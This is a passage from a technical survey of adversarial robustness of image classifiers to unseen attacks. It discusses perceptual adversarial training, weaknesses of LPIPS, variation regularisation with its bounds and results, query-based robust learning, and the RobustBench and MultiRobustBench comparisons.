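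### Whether the test attacks were really unseen

Dai and colleagues object that the LPIPS attack is the strongest in these tests and that its perturbation set contains a large part of the other attacks' sets. StAdv may not be used in training, but if most StAdv images are within the LPIPS limit, PAT has already prepared the model for them. Such attacks hardly count as "unseen" in the strict sense, which requires the attacker to go beyond the perturbations allowed in training.

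Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence of overlap, finding that nearly every image on which an L2 or StAdv attack succeeded was also vulnerable to LPA. This does not prove that one set contains the other, since two attacks can fool a model with different altered copies of the same photograph. The effect of the training limit is more direct evidence. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for PAT with AlexNet at three limits. The first row comes from Dai and colleagues and the others from Laidlaw and colleagues.

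| LPIPS limit in training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.7 | 80.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 16.7 |
| 1.0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Training did not include StAdv in any of the three rows. With a limit of 0.5, PAT resists StAdv no better than L2 training does. Accuracy under StAdv rises only as the limit grows, which suggests that most of the gain comes from making the limit large enough to include the attack's perturbations.

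The average LPIPS distance of the test attacks was 1.13, slightly above the highest limit in the table. But Fast-LPA often exceeds its limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to self-bounded training at 0.5, the results closely matched training without projection at 0.4, so skipping the projection seems to extend the limit by about a quarter. If the same holds for AlexNet, a nominal limit of 1 is effectively about 1.25, which is above the average distance of the test attacks.

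The objection applies less to self-bounded PAT. The average test attack was at a distance of 0.88, as measured by the trained network itself, while the nominal training limit was 0.5, or about 0.63 with the same adjustment. Union accuracy was still 21.9 per cent, so some robustness probably extended beyond the training limit.

The best reply to Dai and colleagues is that PAT is meant to cover attacks that haven't been specified in advance. PAT needs no code for StAdv, and the same training should cover an attack that nobody has described yet, as long as its changes are small in LPIPS distance. On this view, the overlap shows that the method works as intended. It also makes the results weak evidence about attacks outside the set.

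Training against a set of images does not guarantee robustness to every image in it. The AlexNet version was trained with a limit of 1, but LPA with a limit of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 9.8 per cent. Fast-LPA, which takes ten steps, probably misses many of the most damaging images during training. A new attack could find them too, although Dai and colleagues raised accuracy under LPA to 30.8 per cent by adding a penalty on changes in the network's features.

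### A distance that an attacker can fool

LPIPS depends on a neural network, which can itself have adversarial examples. It may give a large distance to a change that nobody notices, so PAT would leave that change out of training. PAT may also train on images that people can easily tell from the original, because LPIPS may give an obvious change a small distance.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) looked for the first kind of error. They changed each pixel value in ImageNet-100 photographs by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, to increase LPIPS as much as possible. Nearly every altered photograph had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but participants in the earlier study noticed 39 per cent of L∞ attacks with a smaller radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), so some of these changes may have been visible.

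They then trained the distance itself adversarially, producing R-LPIPS. Attacks limited to an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5 reduced the accuracy of AlexNet-based PAT on CIFAR-10 to 0.2 per cent. R-LPIPS gave the altered photographs much smaller values than LPIPS did, so the same numerical limit probably allows larger changes. The result therefore does not show how much of the extra drop in accuracy comes from a better match with human perception.

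Other distances have the same weakness. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 cases in which every human judge agreed which of two distorted images looked more like a reference image, then slightly changed the more similar one. Such changes could reverse the ranking given by every distance tested, including LPIPS. StAdv changes designed to fool LPIPS also fooled other distances, so replacing LPIPS with another distance may not remove the gap.

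Researchers still use LPIPS to judge attacks. *DASH* (2025) combines several Lp attacks, learning to weight them so that the result causes errors with little visible distortion. It reports a higher success rate than AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack, and better image quality on measures including LPIPS.

### Newer distances and visible changes

Newer perceptual distances use larger networks but are not necessarily more robust. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested DINO, a network trained on images without labels. DINO agreed with people 90.2 per cent of the time about which of two images was more similar to a third. An L∞ attack with a radius of 4/255 reduced this to 1.1 per cent.

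They fine-tuned the network with a surrogate loss that needs no labels:

minimise over φ: E [ max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all δ in the allowed set ]

φ₀ is the original network's output and φ is the new one's. The loss keeps the output for an attacked image close to the original output for the clean image. Agreement with people rose slightly to 90.9 per cent on clean images, and was 72.2 per cent under the L∞ attack. It was also 73.2 per cent under an L2 attack that the fine-tuning had not used, so robustness carried over between these two norms. On BAPPS, the dataset used to tune the original LPIPS, agreement under attack was much lower, at 23.7 per cent for L∞ and 18.2 per cent for L2.

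Croce and colleagues applied the new distances to image search and to filtering unsafe images. A more robust distance might also close some of the gaps in PAT, but they did not test this.

A better perceptual distance would still leave out attacks that people can see. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, is obvious but doesn't change the sign's meaning. Laidlaw and colleagues place such patch attacks outside their threat model. Raising the LPIPS limit enough to include them would also allow many other large changes, and clean accuracy already fell by 15 points when the limit rose from 0.5 to 1.

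Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, instead measure whether a change moves an image towards another class. For an image x and a change δ, their measure is

threat(x, δ) = max of max(δ · u, 0) / g(u), over all directions u

Each u is a unit vector pointing from x towards a training image of a different class, and g(u) is half the distance to that image. Suppose the only such image is 40 units away, so g is 20. A 10-unit change straight towards it has a threat of 0.5, while one in the opposite direction has a threat of zero.

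On ImageNet, this measure gave low values to many strong blurs and much visible noise, and high values to the difference between two photographs of different classes. DreamSim, a recent neural perceptual distance, also separated the two groups fairly well. The set of changes below a given threat is convex with flat sides, so projecting onto it is much easier than projecting onto a DreamSim or LPIPS set, and the measure needs no neural network that an attacker could fool. But it derives its directions from only 50 training images per class. A change orthogonal to all of these directions has zero threat however large it is, so a low value does not guarantee that a person could still recognise the subject.

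## Variation regularisation

Perceptual adversarial training covers more attacks by training on a wider set of altered images. Variation regularisation instead keeps the same training attack and penalises differences in the network's outputs across the images that this attack can produce. Dai and colleagues derived the penalty from a bound on how much worse a model can perform against a stronger attacker than the one it trained against. They use the strict sense of an unseen attack, in which the target threat model T contains everything in the source threat model S and more.

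### Two parts of the generalisation gap

During training, the developer can measure the loss under the source attack on the training images. The loss that matters is the one under the target attack on new images. Dai and colleagues split the difference between them into two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [ L_T(f) − L_S(f) ] + [ L_S(f) − L̂_S(f) ]

L_T and L_S are the expected worst-case losses on new images under the target and source threat models, and L̂_S is the average worst-case source loss on the training images. The first bracket is the threat-model gap and the second is the sample gap. Suppose the source attack produces an average loss of 0.3 on the training images and 0.5 on new ones, and the target attack produces 1.2 on new ones. The threat-model gap is then 0.7 and the sample gap is 0.2, for a total gap of 0.9.

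Robust overfitting increases the sample gap, and the main effect of extra data is to reduce it. If the target threat model lies inside the source threat model, the threat-model gap is zero or negative, so the developer only has to worry about the sample gap. Against an unseen attacker, the threat-model gap can be large, and Dai and colleagues knew of no earlier bound on it.

### Variation and the bound

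The bound treats the network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. The variation of h over a threat model N is the expected largest distance between the features of any two images that the attacker can produce from the same original:

V(h, N) = E [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, over all x₁ and x₂ in N(x) ]

For example, an image might have two pixels and a single linear feature with weights (3, 4). In an L2 ball of radius 0.1, the two points whose features differ most are 0.2 apart along the direction of the weights. The weight vector has length 5, so the variation is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. In an L∞ ball of the same radius, the two points are at opposite corners, where both pixels differ by 0.2, so the variation is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4. Doubling the L∞ radius doubles the variation to 2.8.

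The theorem limits the threat-model gap in terms of variation over the target:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here ρ and σ are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classifier, the most that each can change per unit of change in its input.

The proof starts with a single image x. The worst target loss minus the worst source loss is at most the largest difference in loss between a point in T(x) and a point in S(x). The difference in loss between two points is at most ρ times the distance between their outputs, and that distance is at most σ times the distance between their features. Since T(x) contains S(x), both points are in T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance within T(x). Averaging over images gives a bound of ρσ times the variation.

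The bound can be loose. In the example, suppose the source is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, the target is the ball of radius 0.2, ρ is 1 and σ is 0.5. The bound is then 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. But the source attacker can already lower the feature by 0.7 from its clean value and the target attacker can lower it by 1.4, so the extra damage is at most 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that gives this figure, using the distance from each target point's features to those of the nearest source point. Unlike the simpler bound, which depends only on the target, it falls to zero when the two threat models are the same.

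### Expansion functions

The developer cannot measure variation over an unknown target. To get round this, Dai and colleagues introduce an expansion function s, which turns source variation into a limit on target variation:

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) ), for every feature extractor h in the chosen class

The function must increase with its input, never be lower than its input, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, lowering the source variation also lowers the upper bound on the target variation, and the developer does not need to know T or s.

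For linear features, expansion functions are easy to find. Doubling the L∞ radius doubles the variation of every linear feature, so s(v) = 2v. With two pixels, moving from an L2 ball to an L∞ ball of the same radius multiplies the variation by at most √2, so s(v) = √2v is enough. For a feature with weights (3, 4), the factor is 1.4. If training halved both weights, variation would halve over all three sets.

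Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists for several linear features at once, from any Lp ball to its union with another, provided that the features do not stretch some directions far more than others. Its slope can grow with the number of inputs, and a steeper slope weakens the guarantee that low source variation gives for the target. In a test with random linear features, an L2 source of radius 0.01 and an L∞ target of radius 0.05, the slope was about 21 with 25 inputs and 39 with 100.

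With non-linear features, the source variation sometimes gives no information about the target variation. Suppose an image has one pixel with a value of 0.5, which the source attacker can change by up to 0.1 and the target attacker by up to 0.2. A feature that equals 0 for pixel values up to 0.6 and 10 above that has a source variation of 0 and a target variation of 10. An expansion function must be zero at zero, so none can bound this feature's target variation.

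Similarly, the first-layer filters of the MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh examined ignored small changes to black pixels but not large ones. In a more extreme example from Dai and colleagues, the source contains only the original image, so every feature extractor has zero source variation, however sharply its features change for nearby images.

The case for the penalty therefore depends on whether an expansion function exists for the networks developers train. Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation in 315 saved versions of 15 ResNet-18 networks for each of two sources, L∞ and L2. In each comparison, including those with StAdv as the target, they could draw a straight line with a fairly small slope above all the points. When StAdv was the source, a straight line fitted poorly because target variation rose much faster near zero. These lines describe only the networks measured,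 but an expansion function has to hold for every network in the class, and a deep network can learn a jump almost as sharp as the one in the example.

They also used the fitted lines to predict the cross-entropy loss under target attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results for networks trained with and without the penalty.

| Source and target | Penalty | Source loss | Predicted target loss | Measured target loss |
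|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 to StAdv | No | 0.93 | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| L∞ 8/255 to StAdv | Yes | 1.26 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2 0.5 to L∞ 8/255 | No | 0.64 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| L2 0.5 to L∞ 8/255 | Yes | 0.85 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| L2 0.5 to L2 1 | No | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2 0.5 to L2 1 | Yes | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some predictions are several times too high. In the last two rows, the measured loss is above the prediction, which cannot happen with a valid upper bound, so at least one of the estimates behind the prediction must have been too low. It may be the estimate of variation, because a gradient search may miss the most distant pair of images.

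The penalty raised the source loss in every case but lowered the target loss by more. Lower confidence could explain part of this. In the L∞ networks, source variation fell from 4.90 to 0.98, and dividing every logit by five would have the same effect without changing any predictions. Accuracy is therefore a better test of the method than loss.

### The penalty and its cost

Adversarial training with variation regularisation minimises the average over training images of

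max ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

The first maximum is over every x′ in S(x), and the second is over every pair x′ and x″ in S(x). In most of the experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the logits. To estimate the penalty, Dai and colleagues start from two random points in the source ball and run ten steps of PGD on both at once to increase the distance between their logits. This search does not use the label.

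TRADES and adversarial logit pairing also penalise changes in the output, but they compare an attacked image with the clean one. Suppose the clean image has a logit of 0, and the allowed changes can raise it to 2 or lower it to −1. The variation is 3, while the largest distance from the clean logit is 2. Variation is never more than twice that distance, so the two kinds of penalty are closely related. Like variation regularisation, manifold regularisation compares two altered images, but it uses a random change and its exact opposite instead of searching for the worst pair.

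The extra search can triple the computation needed for adversarial training. For L2 attacks, using a single PGD step for both the attack and the penalty worked nearly as well as using ten. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 10.1 per cent accuracy on the union of the tested attacks, compared with 11.8 per cent with ten steps and 0.3 per cent for ten-step adversarial training without the penalty. The single-step version did not work well for L∞ attacks, where one-step adversarial training is unreliable even without the penalty.

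### Results with L∞ and L2 training

Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The source was either an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 or an L2 ball of radius 0.5. In each test, the attacker could use either the source attack or a new one, so the target always contained the source.

The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 networks, except in rows marked WRN, which are for a WideResNet-28-10. The larger L∞ attack has a radius of 12/255 and the larger L2 attack has a radius of 1. The union covers these two attacks, the source attack, StAdv and ReColor.

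| Dataset and source | λ | Clean | Source attack | Larger L∞ | Larger L2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ (WRN) | 0 | 85.9 | 49.9 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
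| CIFAR-10, L∞ (WRN) | 0.7 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 35.1 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 0 | 60.9 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 16.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 0.75 | 51.5 | 38.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 0 | 54.9 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 0.2 | 49.0 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 0 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 1 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 9.5 | 80.4 | 18.0 | 6.8 |
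| ImageNette, L∞ | 0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 32.4 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 0.1 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 35.6 | 50.8 | 42.4 | 31.8 |

The penalty raised union accuracy in every comparison. The largest gain was on StAdv, where the CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks improved by almost 34 points. Accuracy under the source attack usually stayed level or rose slightly, but fell by 1.9 points for the ImageNette network trained on L2 attacks.

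Clean accuracy fell every time, by between 2.6 and 13.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the L2 network lost 9.4 points of clean accuracy and gained only 2.7 points of union accuracy. The losses also depend on the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.3, the WideResNet had 83.5 per cent clean accuracy and 9.8 per cent union accuracy. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 0.7 raised union accuracy by only 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points.

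The gains on CIFAR-10 were much larger than the variation between runs. Over three random seeds, the penalty raised the union accuracy of the L∞-trained ResNet-18 from 2.2 to 13.4 per cent, with standard deviations below one point. Dai and colleagues did not repeat the other experiments because of the computation required. For every network, they reported results from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which may slightly inflate all the figures.

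Dai and colleagues saw little sign of gradient masking in the Lp results, since the black-box Square Attack found no successful changes that the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack had missed. That check did not cover StAdv, where the gains were largest. The ReColor results are less reliable. For the L2 network with the penalty, the reported accuracy is 67.3 per cent when the attacker can use either L2 changes or ReColor, but 60.1 per cent under ReColor alone. Giving the attacker a second option cannot raise accuracy, so the two tests probably used ReColor attacks of different strengths.

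Training directly on every attack still gave better protection in most cases. With the MAX objective of Tramèr and Boneh, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 27.2 per cent union accuracy, compared with about 11 per cent for networks trained with the penalty. Dai and colleagues treat MAX as an upper bound, because it uses attacks in training that their method does not.

### Other training attacks and TRADES

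The penalty also improved results when StAdv or ReColor was the source attack, partly by making training more effective against that attack. Without the penalty, a network trained on ten-step ReColor attacks overfitted to the short attack. Its accuracy was 86.6 per cent against a ten-step test attack but only 39.1 per cent against a 100-step one. The penalty raised accuracy against the 100-step attack to 72.9 per cent.

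When combined with TRADES, the penalty more clearly reduced accuracy under the source attack. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks, it raised union accuracy from 1.0 to 14.7 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 86.8 to 79.8 per cent and source accuracy from 69.0 to 64.8 per cent. With TRADES alone, the network's accuracy under StAdv was only 1.9 per cent. On CIFAR-100 with L∞ attacks, adding the penalty raised union accuracy only from 3.3 to 3.4 per cent.

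### Combination with perceptual training

Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training, using a version of Fast-LPA that searches within the LPIPS limit for two images with very different logits. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. The union covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks. The two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA, have an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

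| LPIPS limit in training | λ | Clean | L∞ | StAdv | Union | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 34.9 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 48.7 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 28.8 | 56.9 | 30.8 |

The headline gain of 21 percentage points under LPA, from 9.8 to 30.8 per cent, was against an attack inside the source threat model. The networks were trained with an LPIPS limit of 1, and the attack's limit was 0.5. By the definition that Dai and colleagues propose, the attack was therefore not unseen. The gain shows that the penalty helped the networks resist changes that training was already meant to cover. On the union of the other four attacks, the penalty added only one point.

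The result at the smaller training limit is better evidence about unseen attacks. The average LPIPS distance of the test attacks was more than twice that limit, so many of them were probably outside the source set. Union accuracy rose from 2.1 to 24.9 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Ordinary perceptual training with a limit of 1 had slightly higher union accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 13.5 points lower.

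The network lost 7.4 points of accuracy under L∞ attacks. Nearly all the gain in union accuracy appeared between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how reliable such a sudden improvement is.

### Later tests of the penalty

Two later papers tested the method on more attacks, but Dai and Mittal co-wrote both, so neither is an independent check. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared each defence with networks trained specifically on each attack. Perceptual training with the penalty ranked first in the worst case, but it scored 3.30 out of 100, compared with 3.04 without the penalty. On at least one attack, it therefore kept only about 3 per cent of the accuracy of a network trained for that attack.

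The second test casts doubt on the need to search for the worst pair. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 12 attacks. They compared variation regularisation with a simpler penalty on the distance between the logits for a clean image and those for the same image with random uniform noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

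| Source and penalty | Clean | Source attack | Average of 12 attacks | Union of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, none | 91.1 | 70.0 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| L2, variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| L2, random noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| L∞, none | 85.5 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| L∞, variation | 82.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| L∞, random noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The noise penalty had slightly higher union accuracy with both sources and needs no gradient search. But its accuracy was lower on clean images and under the source attack, where the L∞ network lost more than ten points. Variation regularisation mostly kept its accuracy under that attack. The penalties also differed in strength, so the table does not show which is better at the same loss of clean accuracy. The same paper proposes a related penalty on the distance from the clean logits, with a bound that does not require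 the target to contain the source.

### Learning by querying an unknown attacker

Variation regularisation assumes that the developer never sees the target attack, so its theory needs an expansion function to connect the source to the target. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) instead assumes nothing about which changes the attacker can make, but lets the learner query the attacker during training.

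In their main setting, the learner can query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on every allowed version of the example or returns a version that the classifier gets wrong. The learner never receives a description of the allowed changes.

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

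1. Start with any classifier produced by an online learner, an algorithm that updates its classifier after each mistake.
2. Query the oracle about each training example in turn.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified version, give it to the online learner with the correct label and update the classifier.
4. Repeat until the classifier passes a full round without a mistake.

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension of the set of possible classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best online learner to make when some classifier in the set fits all the data. Suppose the classifiers are 1,024 cut-off points on a line, with one label on each side. The learner can predict by a majority vote of the cut-offs that fit everything seen so far. Every mistake rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and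 the Littlestone dimension is 10.

If some classifier in the set has zero robust risk, the number of training examples that CycleRobust needs is proportional to

(Littlestone dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

for a robust error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of queries is at most the number of examples multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. With 1,024 cut-offs, an error of 5 per cent and a failure probability of 1 per cent, this gives about 290 examples and 2,900 queries, ignoring a constant factor. Another algorithm can need far fewer examples but may need exponentially more queries.

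Montasser and colleagues prove that a set of classifiers is learnable in this way, whatever changes the attacker is allowed, only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This excludes some very simple sets, such as threshold classifiers whose cut-off can be any real number, because an opponent can always force another mistake. Even a learner that knows the full distribution of clean examples needs more queries as the Littlestone dimension grows, although for most sets the proven minimum grows extremely slowly.

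This theory guarantees a low robust error, whereas the variation bound limits only the gap between two losses, which is zero even for a useless network that gives every image the same output. However, a perfect oracle is rarely practical, because somebody has to program the allowed changes into it and finding every possible mistake of a deep network is generally intractable. Montasser and colleagues also say their methods may not be easy to implement.

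For imperfect attackers such as PGD, they give a weaker guarantee that covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker does not adapt. They also consider a deployed model that learns from each successful attack once somebody supplies the correct label. If some classifier in the set resists every allowed change, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, which is ten in the example with 1,024 cut-offs, even if the attacker changes its methods. This defence learns only from attacks that have already succeeded, while variation regularisation is meant to reduce the damage from an attack the first time it appears.

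## MultiRobustBench and comparisons across many attacks and datasets

The papers on TRADES, perceptual training and variation regularisation each use their own attacks, attack sizes and networks, so their results are hard to compare. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running the same attacks on every model. RobustBench mainly ranks models by robustness to one Lp attack, while MultiRobustBench tests each model on nine types of attack.

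### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. On the L∞ and L2 boards, models are ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody has found one. The corruption boards involve no attacker, and a model's score is its average accuracy over many corruptions and severities. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model instead of relying on the developer's figures.

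The table shows the top model on each of four leaderboards as of May 2026, according to the lists that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset and attack | Architecture | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
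| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

All the listed models come from papers dated 2024 or earlier. The highest L∞ score on CIFAR-10 was 65.87 per cent in late 2020, according to an older copy of the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, and has since risen by about eight points. The original TRADES network has fallen from 19th place to 64th. One early regularised defence, which trained the network's Jacobian to resemble natural images, scored 0.26 per cent.

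Extra data accounts for much of the progress. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14 per cent without extra data and 65.87 per cent with it. The same architecture later reached 70.69 per cent with TRADES and a large set of generated images.

### Why a high rank does not settle the matter

Each Lp leaderboard tests models under the threat model that their developers used in training, so a high rank is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks. Croce and colleagues give an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest fog in a standard set of corruptions. The table compares accuracy on those images with L∞ robust accuracy, in per cent.

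| Training | L∞ robust accuracy | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 74.4 |
| Adversarial training (Robustness library) | 49.25 | 38.8 |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 53.42 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 59.53 | 31.1 |

All three robust models do much worse than the ordinary one, and the least robust of the three does best in fog.

Averaged over all corruptions, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network averages 73.46 per cent, compared with 82.82 per cent for a larger network trained on L∞ attacks and 88.23 per cent for the same architecture trained on L2 attacks. On ImageNet, however, an ordinary ResNet-50 averages 39.48 per cent and a wider network trained on L∞ attacks averages 36.09 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ in size and sometimes in training data, but they suggest the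 benefit for corrupted images depends on the dataset.

### Knowledge sets

Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench around a game between a developer and an attacker. The environment defines the set K of attacks that can occur at test time. The developer's knowledge set contains the attacks they can use to train or select a model. The developer wins if the model's error under K is within a fixed factor of the lowest error any model of the same kind could reach.

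With full knowledge, the knowledge set equals K, as when Tramèr and Boneh tested networks on the attacks used in training. With partial knowledge, the two sets overlap but differ. A developer who trains only on L2 attacks has partial knowledge if the attacker can use L2 attacks or StAdv. With no knowledge, the sets share no attacks, for example when the developer prepares for small Lp changes and the attacker uses a patch.

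The 16 models in MultiRobustBench all had partial or no knowledge of the test attacks. Six were trained on a single Lp attack and five on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Three used variation regularisation, one used perceptual adversarial training, and one used manifold regularisation without adversarial examples.

The nine attack types are L1, L2, L∞, StAdv, elastic, ReColor, two kinds of JPEG attack and attacks within an LPIPS limit. Each has 20 sizes, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The largest L∞ radius is 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. For each image, a binary search finds the smallest size at which the attack succeeds, and these smallest sizes give the model's accuracy at every size. To save time, Dai and colleagues used only two gradient-based parts of AutoAttack for the Lp attacks, so the benchmark could overestimate the robustness of a model that masks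 its gradients.

### The competitiveness ratio

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy known for each attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (best known accuracy)

In practice, the best known accuracy is the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks trained specifically on that attack. A larger or better-trained network can therefore score above 100.

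Suppose a model has accuracies of 30 and 9 per cent under two attacks, and the best known models reach 60 and 90 per cent. The model achieves 50 and 10 per cent of the best known accuracies, so its average score is 30 and its worst-case score is 10. MultiRobustBench has one leaderboard for each score, calculated over the 180 attacks and clean images.

UAR, the score behind ImageNet-UA, instead adds up the accuracies at all sizes of an attack before dividing. If the two attacks in the example were different sizes of the same attack, UAR would be 100 × 39/150 = 26. The competitiveness ratio divides at each size separately, so very strong attacks can distort it in a way that they don't distort UAR.

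Dai and colleagues argue that union accuracy can hide differences between defences. If one attack defeats even the models trained against it, every defence has a low union accuracy, however well it does on the other attacks. The worst-case ratio allows for this by comparing a defence's accuracy on each attack with that of a model trained specifically against that attack.

### Good averages and poor worst cases

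The table shows the top three models on each leaderboard in the 2023 paper. Clean accuracy is a percentage.

| Leaderboard | Defence | Clean accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Three Lp attacks and learned noise, with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | TRADES on L2 attacks, with synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average | Three Lp attacks and learned noise | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.47 | 3.30 |
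| Worst case | Perceptual training | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularisation | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The method with learned noise also uses a regulariser, which penalises differences between the predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. It trains on one randomly chosen Lp attack at a time, and a separate generator learns to produce the noise. The TRADES network did almost as well on average with only L2 attacks in training, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that L2 training transfers well. The top two methods both trained on extra data, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the loss.

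The three models with the best worst-case performance ranked fourth to sixth in average performance and had the lowest clean accuracy of all 16. The perceptual models also had an advantage on LPIPS attacks, one of the nine attack types, because the benchmark tests these attacks only up to half the limit used to train those models.

In the worst case, every model did worse than random guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that labels every image as a dog is right 10 per cent of the time under any attack. Its worst-case score would be at least 10, because the best known accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. That is three times the highest score in the table, so the worst-case score is informative only alongside clean accuracy or the average score.

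Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. A network trained on L∞ attacks with extra data had the best average ratio over the 20 elastic attacks, at 38.48. The best average ratio on StAdv was 50.35, from perceptual training.

### The stability constant

A model may resist the attack used in training but fail on another that is no harder. The stability constant measures the steepest such change:

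stability constant = max | acc(P₁) − acc(P₂) | / | s(P₁) − s(P₂) |

P₁ is a condition in the developer's knowledge set, which includes clean images, and P₂ is any other test condition. The difficulty s is the error rate of the specialist networks. The maximum is taken only over pairs whose difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. Suppose the specialists' error rates are 40 per cent on a known attack and 42 per cent on a new one. If a model's accuracy is 60 per cent on the known attack and 30 per cent on the new one, the ratio for this pair is 30/2 = 15.

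A lower constant is better, but Dai and colleagues recommend comparing only models trained with the same threat model. Variation regularisation lowered the constant in all three such comparisons.

| Training attack | Without variation regularisation | With variation regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 2,309.5 | 1,801.0 |
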